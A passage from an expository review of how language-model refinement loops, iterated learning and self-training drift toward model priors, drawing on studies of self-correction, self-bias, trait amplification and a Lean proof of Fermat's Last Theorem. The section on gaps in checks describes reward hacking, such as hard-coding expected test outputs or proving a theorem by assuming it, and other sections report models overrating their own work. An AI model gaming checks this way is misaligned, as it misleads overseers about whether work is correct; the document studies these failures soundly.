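The olympiad result also depended on a strong model. In the experiment described earlier, the same procedure solved only two of nine hard competition problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because the small model's usual answer to each of the nine was wrong, but it fits the finding that small models check answers poorly.

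### Second thoughts inside long reasoning

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer and often check their work along the way, so a single response can contain something like a refinement loop. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses from each of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find each point where a response reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

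More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how often models corrected wrong answers, because most first answers were already right. A better measure is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right at the next attempt, which was about 4% to 6% in the smaller models that Kang and colleagues trained. Small gains can still matter when few errors remain. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first apparent answer lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which suggests that continuing had removed about a fifth of its errors.

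The definition also leaves out any checking before the first complete answer. If a model fixes an error halfway through a calculation, Kang and colleagues count the result as a correct first try. Their study therefore shows that reconsidering a finished answer rarely helps, but not that models never correct themselves.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, reached a similar conclusion about two older reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers in its final checks, all of them formatting errors. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning without testing it for errors.

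A more demanding prompt worked better. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself, cut each response off after the first wrong answer, and asked the model to look for the cause of the error, consider what would have happened under other choices, and adjust its strategy. It then corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or 69%.

This shows that the models could often have solved the problems, but the researchers had to know which answers were wrong to choose the cases. If the prompt were applied to every answer, it could also make right answers wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was right 87% of the time on the study's competition problems. At that accuracy, a prompt that corrects 69% of wrong answers improves the overall score only if it makes less than about 10% of right answers wrong. Newer models may need less prompting, since Chen and colleagues found more effective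 self-checks in MiniMax-M2.

Training could also improve self-correction, but the common methods mostly improve the first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two models on reasoning that contained either one possible answer or six, with the same total amount of text. The examples with six answers raised final accuracy by about 4 points, with 3.75 coming from first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Adding more examples of successful correction made no clear difference.

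The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earns a reward. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 4.6 points in one with 32 billion, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. A likely reason is that such training usually rewards a correct final answer, whichever attempt produced it. Rewarding the improvement from one draft to the next would train correction more directly.

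### Repeating the same mistake

A model can state a rule correctly in its critique and then break it again. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people question their first intuition. In one example from the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and could not copy an existing test item.

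Three language models judged the questions and flagged failures. The original model then explained each failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed retries repeated the same type of failure. The researchers estimated that about 75% would have repeated it by chance, given how common each type was.

Most of the improvement could have come from trying again. The judges left successful questions alone, so the pass rate could only rise. An independent second attempt at each failed question, with the same 23% chance of success, would have raised the pass rate to about 41%. When models had to invent questions, the pass rate reached 28%, slightly below the 31% expected from independent second attempts. But when they had to find and adapt existing puzzles, it reached 60%, well above the expected 49%.

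These comparisons are rough because some sessions were harder than others and the automatic judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers. They still suggest that reflection helped with one task but made little difference to the other. Outside judges identified the failed questions for the models, so a model working alone might have done worse.

### When models overrate their own work

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied what happens when a model's own score decides which revisions survive. They define self-bias as the average amount by which the model's scores exceed an independent measure of quality:

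bias = average of (model's score − independent score)

An average can hide a lopsided pattern, such as many small overestimates balanced by a few large underestimates. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured asymmetry with a statistic called distance skewness. If x stands for the scoring error on each output, then, taken over all pairs of outputs:

skewness = 1 − (sum of |x(i) − x(j)|) ÷ (sum of |x(i) + x(j)|)

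Errors of +5 and −5 give a skewness of 0, and errors of +5 and +5 give 1.

Six models, including GPT-4, translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. In each round, each model listed errors in its translation, revised it and scored the revision. It deducted one point for a minor error and five for a major error, down to a minimum score of −25. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

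For most of the translations, a program that compares them with a reference translation supplied the independent score. A graduate student also graded 50 Yoruba examples for each of three models, before refinement and after ten rounds. The table shows the self-bias measured against the student's scores:

| Model | Bias at the start | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness at the start | Skewness after ten rounds |
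|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The translations did not measurably improve. For example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice as one about four rats. Its two revisions kept this error and changed little except the style, replacing "he added" with "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". GPT-4 raised its own score for the translation from −11 to 0, a perfect mark, while the human score stayed at about −11.

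In a writing task, the models had to include about 30 given words in a short text. GPT-3.5 used all the words in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% of its drafts by the fifth round, after which progress stalled. Its estimate of its success rose much faster. Self-bias also grew over the rounds on 100 competition mathematics problems. A loop can therefore improve an answer while the model's judgement of it becomes less reliable.

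Growing self-bias resembles a pull toward the prior because the model's preferences determine which drafts are kept. If the model gives high scores to the kind of text it tends to write, the loop will select that text whether or not it is accurate. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may favor text in a style like their own. The rats example is consistent with this, since the revisions became more polished but the meaning stayed wrong.

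But self-bias can also grow without any such preference. Suppose that ten revisions are as good as the first draft, and that the model's scores contain only random errors. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring of the eleven drafts will tend to keep one that the model overrated by chance. On average, the highest of eleven scores lies about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the random errors had a standard deviation of four points, selection alone would produce almost all of GPT-4's increase. It would not explain why GPT-4 overrated its first drafts by eight points before any selection.

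Even that initial bias might be general leniency. To show that a model favors its own writing, researchers would need to have it score comparable translations by other writers too. Self-bias measures the difference between two scores, so it can't show whether the translations moved toward the prior. To show that, researchers would also need the tests described earlier, in which loops start from different translations of the same sentence.

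### Convergence toward the instruction

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, examined a loop in which the instruction has more influence than any fixed preference. They told Zephyr-7B, a small open model, to make its answers less biased or toxic, and repeated the instruction for five or ten rounds. The answers improved and then leveled off, usually after one round for multiple-choice questions and within about six for toxic text.

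The researchers then reversed the instruction. They tracked a signal in the model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic text from harmless text. Under immoral instructions, the signal settled on the toxic side, further toward toxicity than when the model had no instruction to revise. A single immoral instruction in the second, fifth or eighth round also moved the signal sharply toward toxicity, even after several rounds of moral instructions.

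The same model therefore reached different end points depending on what the prompt asked for, which is another reason not to treat an end point as just the model's prior. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the instruction is repeated in every round and acts as evidence each time.

The model also became more certain over the rounds, although it received no new information. Liu, Mao and colleagues regard stable performance as a strength of moral self-correction. Stability is a strength when the instruction describes the goal well and the model can recognize whether an answer meets it. For a factual question, greater certainty would help only if the model were settling on the right answer.

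### Judging research proposals

Many tasks have no answer that a model can check by calculation. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters were strongly confident. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

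The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Almost all the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so these results can't rank the models reliably. But they show that strong performance on other tasks has not come with a clear ability to make this kind of judgement.

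The researchers' judgments are an uncertain standard, since they agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent around ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had used little computation and could not search the web. Both the researchers and the models might judge better with more effort.

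A model that judges its answers only slightly better than chance can still benefit from a refinement loop, but only if enough of its revisions are improvements. Suppose it compares each revision with the previous draft and picks the better one 60% of the time. If half of its revisions are improvements, then in 100 rounds it accepts 30 improvements and 20 changes for the worse. If only 30% are improvements, it accepts 18 improvements and 28 changes for the worse, and the draft deteriorates.

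Successive drafts of one proposal are probably harder to compare than the pairs in TASTE. Baig and colleagues chose proposals that researchers had rated far apart, whereas a revision may change only a few sentences. A model that does little better than chance on the TASTE pairs has little basis for choosing among its own revisions.

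## What feedback from outside the loop changes

A model with little basis for choosing among its own revisions can still improve if something else rejects the bad ones. A compiler can reject a broken program, a proof checker can reject a faulty proof, and a reader can point out a mistake in a summary. In the Bayesian account, such a check rules out some candidate answers, and the prior affects only the choice among the rest.

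### How a check moves the limit

Suppose a museum closes on Wednesdays, but each person in a chain starts out giving Monday a 70% chance of being the closing day, Tuesday 20% and Wednesday 10%. As before, each person hears a remark from the previous one and samples a day from the posterior. This time, each person also has a photograph of visitors inside the museum last Monday. Anyone who samples "Monday" discards it and samples again.

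Let a(h) be the chance that the check accepts hypothesis h. Here it is 0 for Monday and 1 for the other days. A learner who sees data d samples h with a probability proportional to P(d|h) × P(h), so the answers that survive the check have probabilities proportional to:

P(d|h) × P(h) × a(h)

A learner without a check would get the same result from a prior proportional to P(h) × a(h). Griffiths and Kalish's theorem therefore still holds, with this altered prior in place of the original:

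long-run share of h = P(h) × a(h) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

The table shows the result for the photograph and for two weaker checks.

| Closing day | No check | Check always rejects Monday | Check rejects Monday 90% of the time | Check always rejects Monday, and Wednesday half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 70% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Tuesday | 20% | 67% | 54% | 80% |
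| Wednesday (true) | 10% | 33% | 27% | 20% |

The photograph raises the share of right answers from 10% to 33%. But Tuesday remains twice as common as Wednesday, because the photograph fits both days equally well and the prior favors Tuesday. The proposition that Ren and colleagues proved implies that learners would settle on Tuesday if they picked the most likely day instead of sampling.

The check has to operate in every round. If only the first person had the photograph, later answers would return to 70% Monday.

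One person would get the same long-run shares by guessing from the prior until the check accepted a guess. In this simple model, then, a long chain adds nothing beyond what the check provides. A real loop can do better when the feedback explains the rejection. For example, a compiler message that identifies a faulty line gives the model new evidence about what to change.

### A rule interpreter and a planted bias

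Ren and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback on their light puzzle. In the puzzle, a model infers which of five objects trigger a light, and a planted sentence biases it toward "screen: off". They gave the model eight examples that fitted two rules equally well. The rules differed only in the screen's status, which was "off" in one and either "on" or "undetermined" in the other. They made the rule with "screen: off" the target, so the planted bias pointed to the right answer.

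Some chains had no feedback. In others, the model checked its own rule against the eight examples in each generation and revised it, as in Self-Refine. In a third set, an external interpreter applied the rule to the examples and reported any that the rule failed to explain. The table shows each chain's final rule.

| Model | Feedback | Examples explained, out of 8 | Ended with "screen: off" | Explained all 8 and had "screen: off" |
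|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | None | 4.8 | 70% | 15% |
| | Model's own check | 7.0 | 40% | 20% |
| | Interpreter | 7.7 | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | None | 5.6 | 80% | 0% |
| | Model's own check | 6.6 | 95% | 35% |
| | Interpreter | 7.4 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 6.4 | 90% | 30% |
| | Model's own check | 7.0 | 60% | 15% |
| | Interpreter | 7.5 | 90% | 50% |

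Feedback from the interpreter produced the best fit to the examples in all three models. Without feedback, 80% of the newer GPT-3.5's chains ended with the screen off, but none of their final rules explained all eight examples. The chains were losing information from the examples as well as drifting toward the bias. The models' own checks also improved the fit, but by less, and they affected the screen's status inconsistently. The experiment used only ten target rules, so differences of 10 or 20 points may be due to chance.

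Even with the interpreter, the newer GPT-3.5's chains reached the target in only 55% of cases, although all of them ended with the screen off. In the other cases, the rule still failed on at least one example. The interpreter could detect a faulty rule, but the model had to fix it.

The interpreter removed almost none of the planted bias, because no example contradicted it. If the other rule had been true, at most 20% of the older GPT-3.5's chains, 10% of Haiku's and none of the newer GPT-3.5's could have ended with the correct rule. More rounds of the same check would not have helped, but a ninth example with only the screen present would have, because the two rules make different predictions for that case.

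A filter can counter a bias if its designers know which bias to expect. Ren and colleagues returned to the acronym task, in which common words such as "OWL" had come to dominate the model's output, and passed only acronyms that were not common words to the next round. When 10 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, the final share was 50%, compared with 96% without the filter. But the filter mostly slowed the drift instead of reversing it. Only one of five starting mixtures ended with a smaller share of common words than it began with. The model kept producing common words from examples that contained none.

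### Choosing whom to copy

Chains of human learners can also use outside feedback to preserve good ideas. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 3,450 people in 20 populations. Participants had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing them two at a time, and a pair in the wrong order swapped places. They earned more for using fewer comparisons.

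The first generation worked alone. In the next eleven, each person saw demonstrations by people from the previous generation and then left a demonstration and a description for the next. Only half the populations could see how well each potential demonstrator had performed before choosing whom to watch.

Two strategies were the most common. Selection sort compares the first image with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on. It always takes 15 comparisons and is easy to explain. Gnome sort compares neighboring images in sweeps and uses each result to decide what to do next. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but people found it harder to describe and learn. In the first generation, 26 of 150 people used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort.

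By the last four generations, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations whose members couldn't see performance, while gnome sort dominated eight of the ten whose members could. Average scores in those generations were 0.43 without performance information and 0.51 with it, on a scale where perfect performance is 1 and selection sort earns 0.55. People working alone had averaged 0.33, so even the populations that drifted toward the easier strategy did better than a first attempt. But they did worse than people in a follow-up experiment who practiced alone for as many trials as four generations.

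Seeing the scores helped because more people chose to watch someone who used gnome sort, the better strategy. Gnome sort was still hard to copy, and about 65% of people who watched a high performer failed to become one. Suppose that 10% of the first generation use gnome sort, that 40% of people who see it manage to copy it, and that nobody reinvents it. If everyone copies one person at random, the share using it falls to 4% in the next generation and 1.6% in the one after. If everyone can choose from eight random people and picks a gnome sorter whenever there is one, the share rises to 23%, then 35%, and levels off near 39%.

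A loop that carries one draft has no comparable set of alternatives to choose from. If it kept several drafts and passed on those with the best external scores, a rare good answer would have more than one chance to survive. The scores in the experiment came from the task itself, so people could recognize that a strategy worked without understanding it.

### Chains that retrain the model

Outside feedback also matters when developers train a model on its own outputs. Such training can change the model's priors as well as its text. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, repeated this process for ten generations with two models of 7 billion parameters. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers further trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, a step called fine-tuning.

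One experiment compared three ways of selecting the training text: keeping all of it, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the best 70%. To find the best 70%, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could extract answers from it, whether it was consistent, and whether it kept its meaning when summarized.

Their main measure was how closely similarities in sentence structure track similarities in meaning. For example, two sentences about one person giving something to another describe similar events, so the score is higher if they also share a structure. The table shows this measure for Meta's Llama 2:

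| Condition | Start | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 in the third generation and then fell. The random filter made no significant difference, so the effect depended on which passages the researchers removed. The same contrast appeared in a separate test of how well the models handled new combinations of familiar sentence parts, where scores fell from 0.34 to 0.21 without a filter and rose to 0.41 with the quality filter.

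The unfiltered chains also drifted toward regular grammar, with the share of regular forms in a set of English verbs rising from 62% to 87%. Regular forms such as "wringed" replaced rare irregular ones such as "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. With the quality filter, the share of regular forms still rose to 71%. A reader can extract an answer from a passage that contains "wringed", so a filter of this kind does little to remove such errors.

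The filter also failed to keep the text close to human writing. The filtered chain reached 0.48 on the main measure, while human texts scored 0.43. This is good evidence that selection can prevent one kind of decline, but weaker evidence that it preserves what the original text contained.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found less cause for alarm. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Roe and colleagues planted traits such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism in open models. In each later cycle, they fine-tuned the original model on the previous version's outputs. Another model rated how strongly each version showed the trait, on a scale up to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained version's score.

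Most traits persisted or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Training on chat responses amplified traits in a few cases, but the effect was fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and faded almost to nothing when they used 26. They also repeated one case of amplification ten times, changing only the later random choices, and never reproduced it. When traits grew, the text usually became incoherent, in one case turning into strings of emojis associated with luck.

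These results can be reconciled with those of Guo and colleagues, who tracked habits that the original model probably already favored, such as regular verb endings. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the original model mostly lacked, then returned to that model in every cycle. If the original model supplies the prior, the theorem predicts that the model's own habits will spread and planted traits will fade. So the finding that planted traits were rarely amplified is not evidence against a pull toward priors.

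The amount of data also helps explain the difference. One trait in Roe and colleagues' experiments stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle. Human chains likewise drift more slowly when people pass on more. Guo and colleagues passed on far more text, but a construction that appears once in 10,000 passages would still supply only five examples per generation. In their unfiltered chains, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

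Some of that loss may come from how words were sampled from the models. Guo and colleagues normally used a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words. Both settings make rare forms less frequent in every generation, even if the model has learned them perfectly. Temperature also affected the speed of the change, with the main score peaking in the second generation at 0.5 and in the fourth at 1.0.

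Roe and colleagues did find reliable amplification with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer over another. The favored answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Traits grew under a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the latest model, often while the text remained coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. Continual training breaks the assumption that every learner has the same prior, because each round changes the prior that the next one starts from. An ordinary refinement loop leaves the model unchanged, so it can't amplify traits in this way.

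### A thousand agents and a proof checker

Mathematics offers an unusually strict external check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that a team of Claude agents had used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines.

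*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours. They received 60 statements to prove, from intermediate milestones to the final theorem. For each statement, an agent wrote a proof, tested it in Lean, revised it if necessary and submitted it to a shared collection, where a grader checked it again. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the original. The agents had a head start, including 47 results from the September proof, so the two runs' times are not directly comparable.

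A chain of reasoning this long would very likely contain an error without a reliable check. The September proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems. If a model got each one right 99.99% of the time, independently and without checking, it would get them all right only about 5% of the time. Lean rejects wrong attempts, so they take time but later work doesn't rely on them. Once Lean accepts a theorem, the agents can build on it, so progress accumulates more than it does when each round rewrites the whole answer.

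The models' priors still influenced the result by affecting which proofs they tried. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, the September proof followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument instead of the more modern proof that the blog's author had been formalizing. Lean's check could accept many routes to the theorem and did not favor any of them.

The agents also needed more than the checker to organize their work. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already proved and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each theorem depended on others. In the later run, they used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

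### Gaps in the check

A loop adapts to its check, including the check's gaps. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement might not mean what its writer intended. If a version of Fermat's Last Theorem mistakenly required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean would accept a very short proof, because no number meets both conditions.

Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in the main Lean library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps. Without these conditions, an agent could finish the job by assuming the theorem it was supposed to prove.

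Software tests leave much larger gaps, because a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs that the tests don't cover. These gaps matter more on harder tasks. Suppose that 2% of a model's programs are wrong but pass the tests, and that the tests catch all the other wrong programs. On an easy task where 60% of its programs are right, 97% of those that pass are right (60 ÷ 62). On a hard task where only 1% are right, the figure is 33% (1 ÷ 3). Repeating the loop until a program passes makes it more likely that the model will produce one that passes, but doesn't make that program more likely to be right.

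A program that passes its tests is less likely to be correct if the model revised it to satisfy the tests themselves, for example by storing the expected outputs in the program. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes current agents as susceptible to it. Keeping some tests out of the loop can expose the problem, because the model can't fit its revisions to them.

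When another language model supplies the feedback, the loop partly optimizes for that model's preferences. In Ren and colleagues' experiment with repeated DPO, a judge model ranked answers by helpfulness, and the answers grew much longer over the rounds. Such judges were known to favor long answers, so the researchers told the judge to prefer concise ones. The answers became shorter and stayed helpful, but a stronger demand for brevity made them significantly less helpful. Ren and colleagues warn that biases nobody has identified can grow in the same way.

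## Whether language models behave like the learners in the theorem

When a check has gaps, the model's own habits determine which of the surviving answers a loop settles on. Griffiths and Kalish's learners use Bayes' rule to combine what they read with what they expect, which is why a chain of them ends at the prior. Language models are trained to predict text, and that training doesn't force them to follow Bayes' rule. If they don't follow it, a loop can still drift, but it may end somewhere other than the model's prior.

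### Chains that recover GPT-4's expectations

The most direct evidence for the analogy comes from Zhu and Griffiths, who ran iterated learning on GPT-4 with 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. They set the temperature to 1 so that the model would sample its answers.

In the lifespan task, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted his total lifespan. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made its next prediction from that age alone. After a prediction of 82 years, for example, the next question might be about a 23-year-old man. The chains converged after an estimated two rounds, and the most common predictions matched those from similar chains of people. GPT-4 did better at predicting how long a pharaoh had reigned than people, who tend to overestimate because they assume modern lifespans.

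In the coin task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten tosses and estimated how many of the next 100 would be heads. A program then simulated ten tosses of a coin with that chance of heads. Chains started at 30%, 50% or 70%, and by the last round most estimates were close to 0% or 100%, as in human experiments. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this distribution of estimates as GPT-4's prior.

However, a learner that just repeated the share of heads it had last seen would produce the same pattern. Ten tosses of a fair coin might give six heads, ten tosses of a 60% coin might then give eight, and a chain that reaches ten heads or none stays there. Roughly 60% of chains that start at 50% would get stuck within 12 rounds. The coin result therefore can't distinguish a strong expectation from plain copying.

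The estimated time to convergence ranged from one round for coins to 11 for film takings, but neither extreme is very informative. The coin estimates kept spreading toward 0% and 100% after the first round. The researchers judged convergence for the causal chains with a test that mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. If they also used it for coins, it would have missed a spread in both directions. The film chains ran for only 12 rounds, which left almost no time to confirm that they had settled by the eleventh.

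A better test is whether the recovered prior predicts judgements outside the chain. In the cause-and-effect test described earlier, the recovered prior predicted judgements better than a uniform prior in three of four comparisons, mostly by small margins, and better than a prior that favors a few strong causes in all four. Zhu and Griffiths did not run this test for lifespans or coins.

These chains also differ from refinement loops because GPT-4 didn't write the input for the next round. It inferred a hypothesis, and a fixed formula produced the new data. The formula discarded most of the previous answer, since an age of 23 reveals little about whether the last prediction was 60 or 90. A refinement loop passes on a whole draft, so it can stay near its starting point for much longer.

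### Why examples might work like evidence

Ren and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect Bayesian behavior. Their argument concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any retraining. They treat the next output as an average over hypotheses about the pattern:

P(next output | examples) = the sum, over all h, of P(next output | h) × P(h | examples)

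As examples accumulate, one hypothesis gains nearly all the probability. Suppose two hypotheses start equally likely and each example is twice as probable under one as under the other. The odds are 2 to 1 after one example and 1,024 to 1 after ten. With enough examples, the model behaves as if it had picked the most likely hypothesis and generated its output from it. Its chain would then end at a peak of the prior instead of reproducing the whole prior.

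The argument assumes much of what is in dispute, because its equation already describes a Bayesian learner. The proof shows which hypothesis such a learner would use, but it doesn't show that a language model is one. The proof also requires many examples, all from a model with the same prior. A refinement loop usually passes only one draft to the next round, and at odds of 2 to 1 neither hypothesis dominates.

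Ren and colleagues acknowledge that practical systems break some of these assumptions, but they report that the predicted trends still appear in their experiments. Biases also grew when they alternated GPT-3.5 with Claude 3, so identical priors may not be necessary. But growing biases are weak evidence that the models follow Bayes' rule, because other kinds of learners can amplify biases too.

### A test that doesn't require knowing the prior

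A Bayesian expects new evidence to leave their belief unchanged on average. In the museum example, a person starts with an 80% probability for Monday and is about to hear a remark that is right 90% of the time. They have a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% chance of hearing "Monday", which would raise their probability for Monday to 97%, and a 26% chance of hearing "Tuesday", which would lower it to 31%. The weighted average of these two results is 0.74 × 97% + 0.26 × 31%, or 80%, the same as the starting probability.

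The same holds for any hypothesis h:

the sum, over all d, of P(d) × P(h|d) = the sum, over all d, of P(d|h) × P(h) = P(h)

A Bayesian's belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next remark equals its current value. A Bayesian who expected the next remark to make them more confident would already have a reason to be more confident now. If a model's beliefs shift in a predictable direction, the model is not following Bayes' rule, whatever its prior is.

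The martingale rule is compatible with the theorem, in which a chain drifts predictably toward the prior. The rule applies to one reasoner who keeps everything learned so far. Each new learner in the chain starts again from the prior and sees only the previous learner's output, so the chain can drift even though no learner can predict their own next change of mind.

### Learning from invented data

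*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the test with a drug trial of 100 patients that has results for only 50. A company gives those results to a language model and has it invent the rest. The invented results add no information about the drug, so on average they shouldn't change the model's estimate of how well the drug works. If they do, the model is learning from its own inventions. A refinement loop without outside feedback creates the same risk, because the model keeps reading its own output.

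In the simplest experiment, models saw 50 results from a simulated coin and continued the sequence. Over the next 25 results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, although GPT-4 often did not. Over the next 100, more models fell outside that range. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

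Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian updating in the models they tested, but a model could still come close to it in any single step. They also point out that small chances of departing from Bayes' rule add up. A model that departs from it in 1% of steps has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Even rare departures therefore matter for a theorem about long chains. If a chain seldom changes its answer, departures that usually favor one answer can largely determine where the chain ends.

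In the coin experiments, GPT-3 came closest to Bayesian behavior, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions is responsible. These models are now far behind the leading ones, but the pattern gives no reason to expect more capable models to be more Bayesian.

### Opinions that harden

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes of belief while models reasoned about a question. The questions concerned future events, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference should accept a research paper. Another language model read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supported a given answer at each stage. The researchers then fitted a line:

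change in belief = M × (earlier belief) + constant + random error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian it should be zero. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. If M is 0.1 and a model starts 40 points more confident in one claim than in another, the gap grows by an average of four points per step.

When models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, and averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for contested opinions. Results were mixed when two copies of a model debated. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. On forecasts, setups with M further from zero tended to be less accurate.

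Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain the positive scores. An early rating that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, which pushes the slope below zero. A more serious possibility is that models state their opinions cautiously at first and more firmly later. Because the ratings measure only what the text expresses, they would then rise even if the models' views had not changed.

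He and colleagues use "prior" for the opinion a model expresses at the start of its reasoning. In a refinement loop, that corresponds more to the first draft, or the model's default answer, than to a background expectation. The theorem implies that the first draft's influence fades as the loop repeats. If opinions harden instead, the model may become more confident in whichever answer it starts with, whether "Lagos" or "Abuja". The results therefore count against Bayesian updating but don't show a pull toward a common end point. To distinguish hardening from such a pull, researchers would need to give the same model different opening opinions, because here each model wrote its own.

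### Drift that settles down

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had two small open models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all the earlier answers in view. They calculated the exact probability each model gave each option, so they didn't need another model to rate its beliefs. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then leveled off. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift.

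This seems to conflict with the coin experiments, where longer sequences did worse, but the models in those experiments began with 50 results already in view, so the tests would have missed a drift confined to the first few answers. Kim and colleagues measured drift over about ten answers, too few to reveal the failures that appeared over 100.

Stable beliefs are necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian updating. A model that answers "B" whatever the evidence has perfectly stable beliefs. Kim and colleagues make the same point and warn that their method stabilizes incorrect beliefs as well as correct ones.

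Their accuracy figures show that a model's answers can stabilize without being accurate. On a set of common-sense questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly. When the researchers pooled its answers from long sequences, accuracy fell to 50%. It returned to 78% when the sequences began with the five independent answers. The prompt for the long sequences included a jumbled string of letters to show the format, which may have encouraged the model to vary its answers, so the drop may come more from the prompt than from the repetition. Either way, the model did not settle at its default answer distribution, where a loop that keeps the question in view would settle under the theorem.

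### Paraphrases that alternate

Some loops never settle on a single version. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models rephrase English texts 15 times, each time working from the latest version. The models soon alternated between two similar sets of wordings. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini wrote that a Senate rule "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", and then returned to the first wording.

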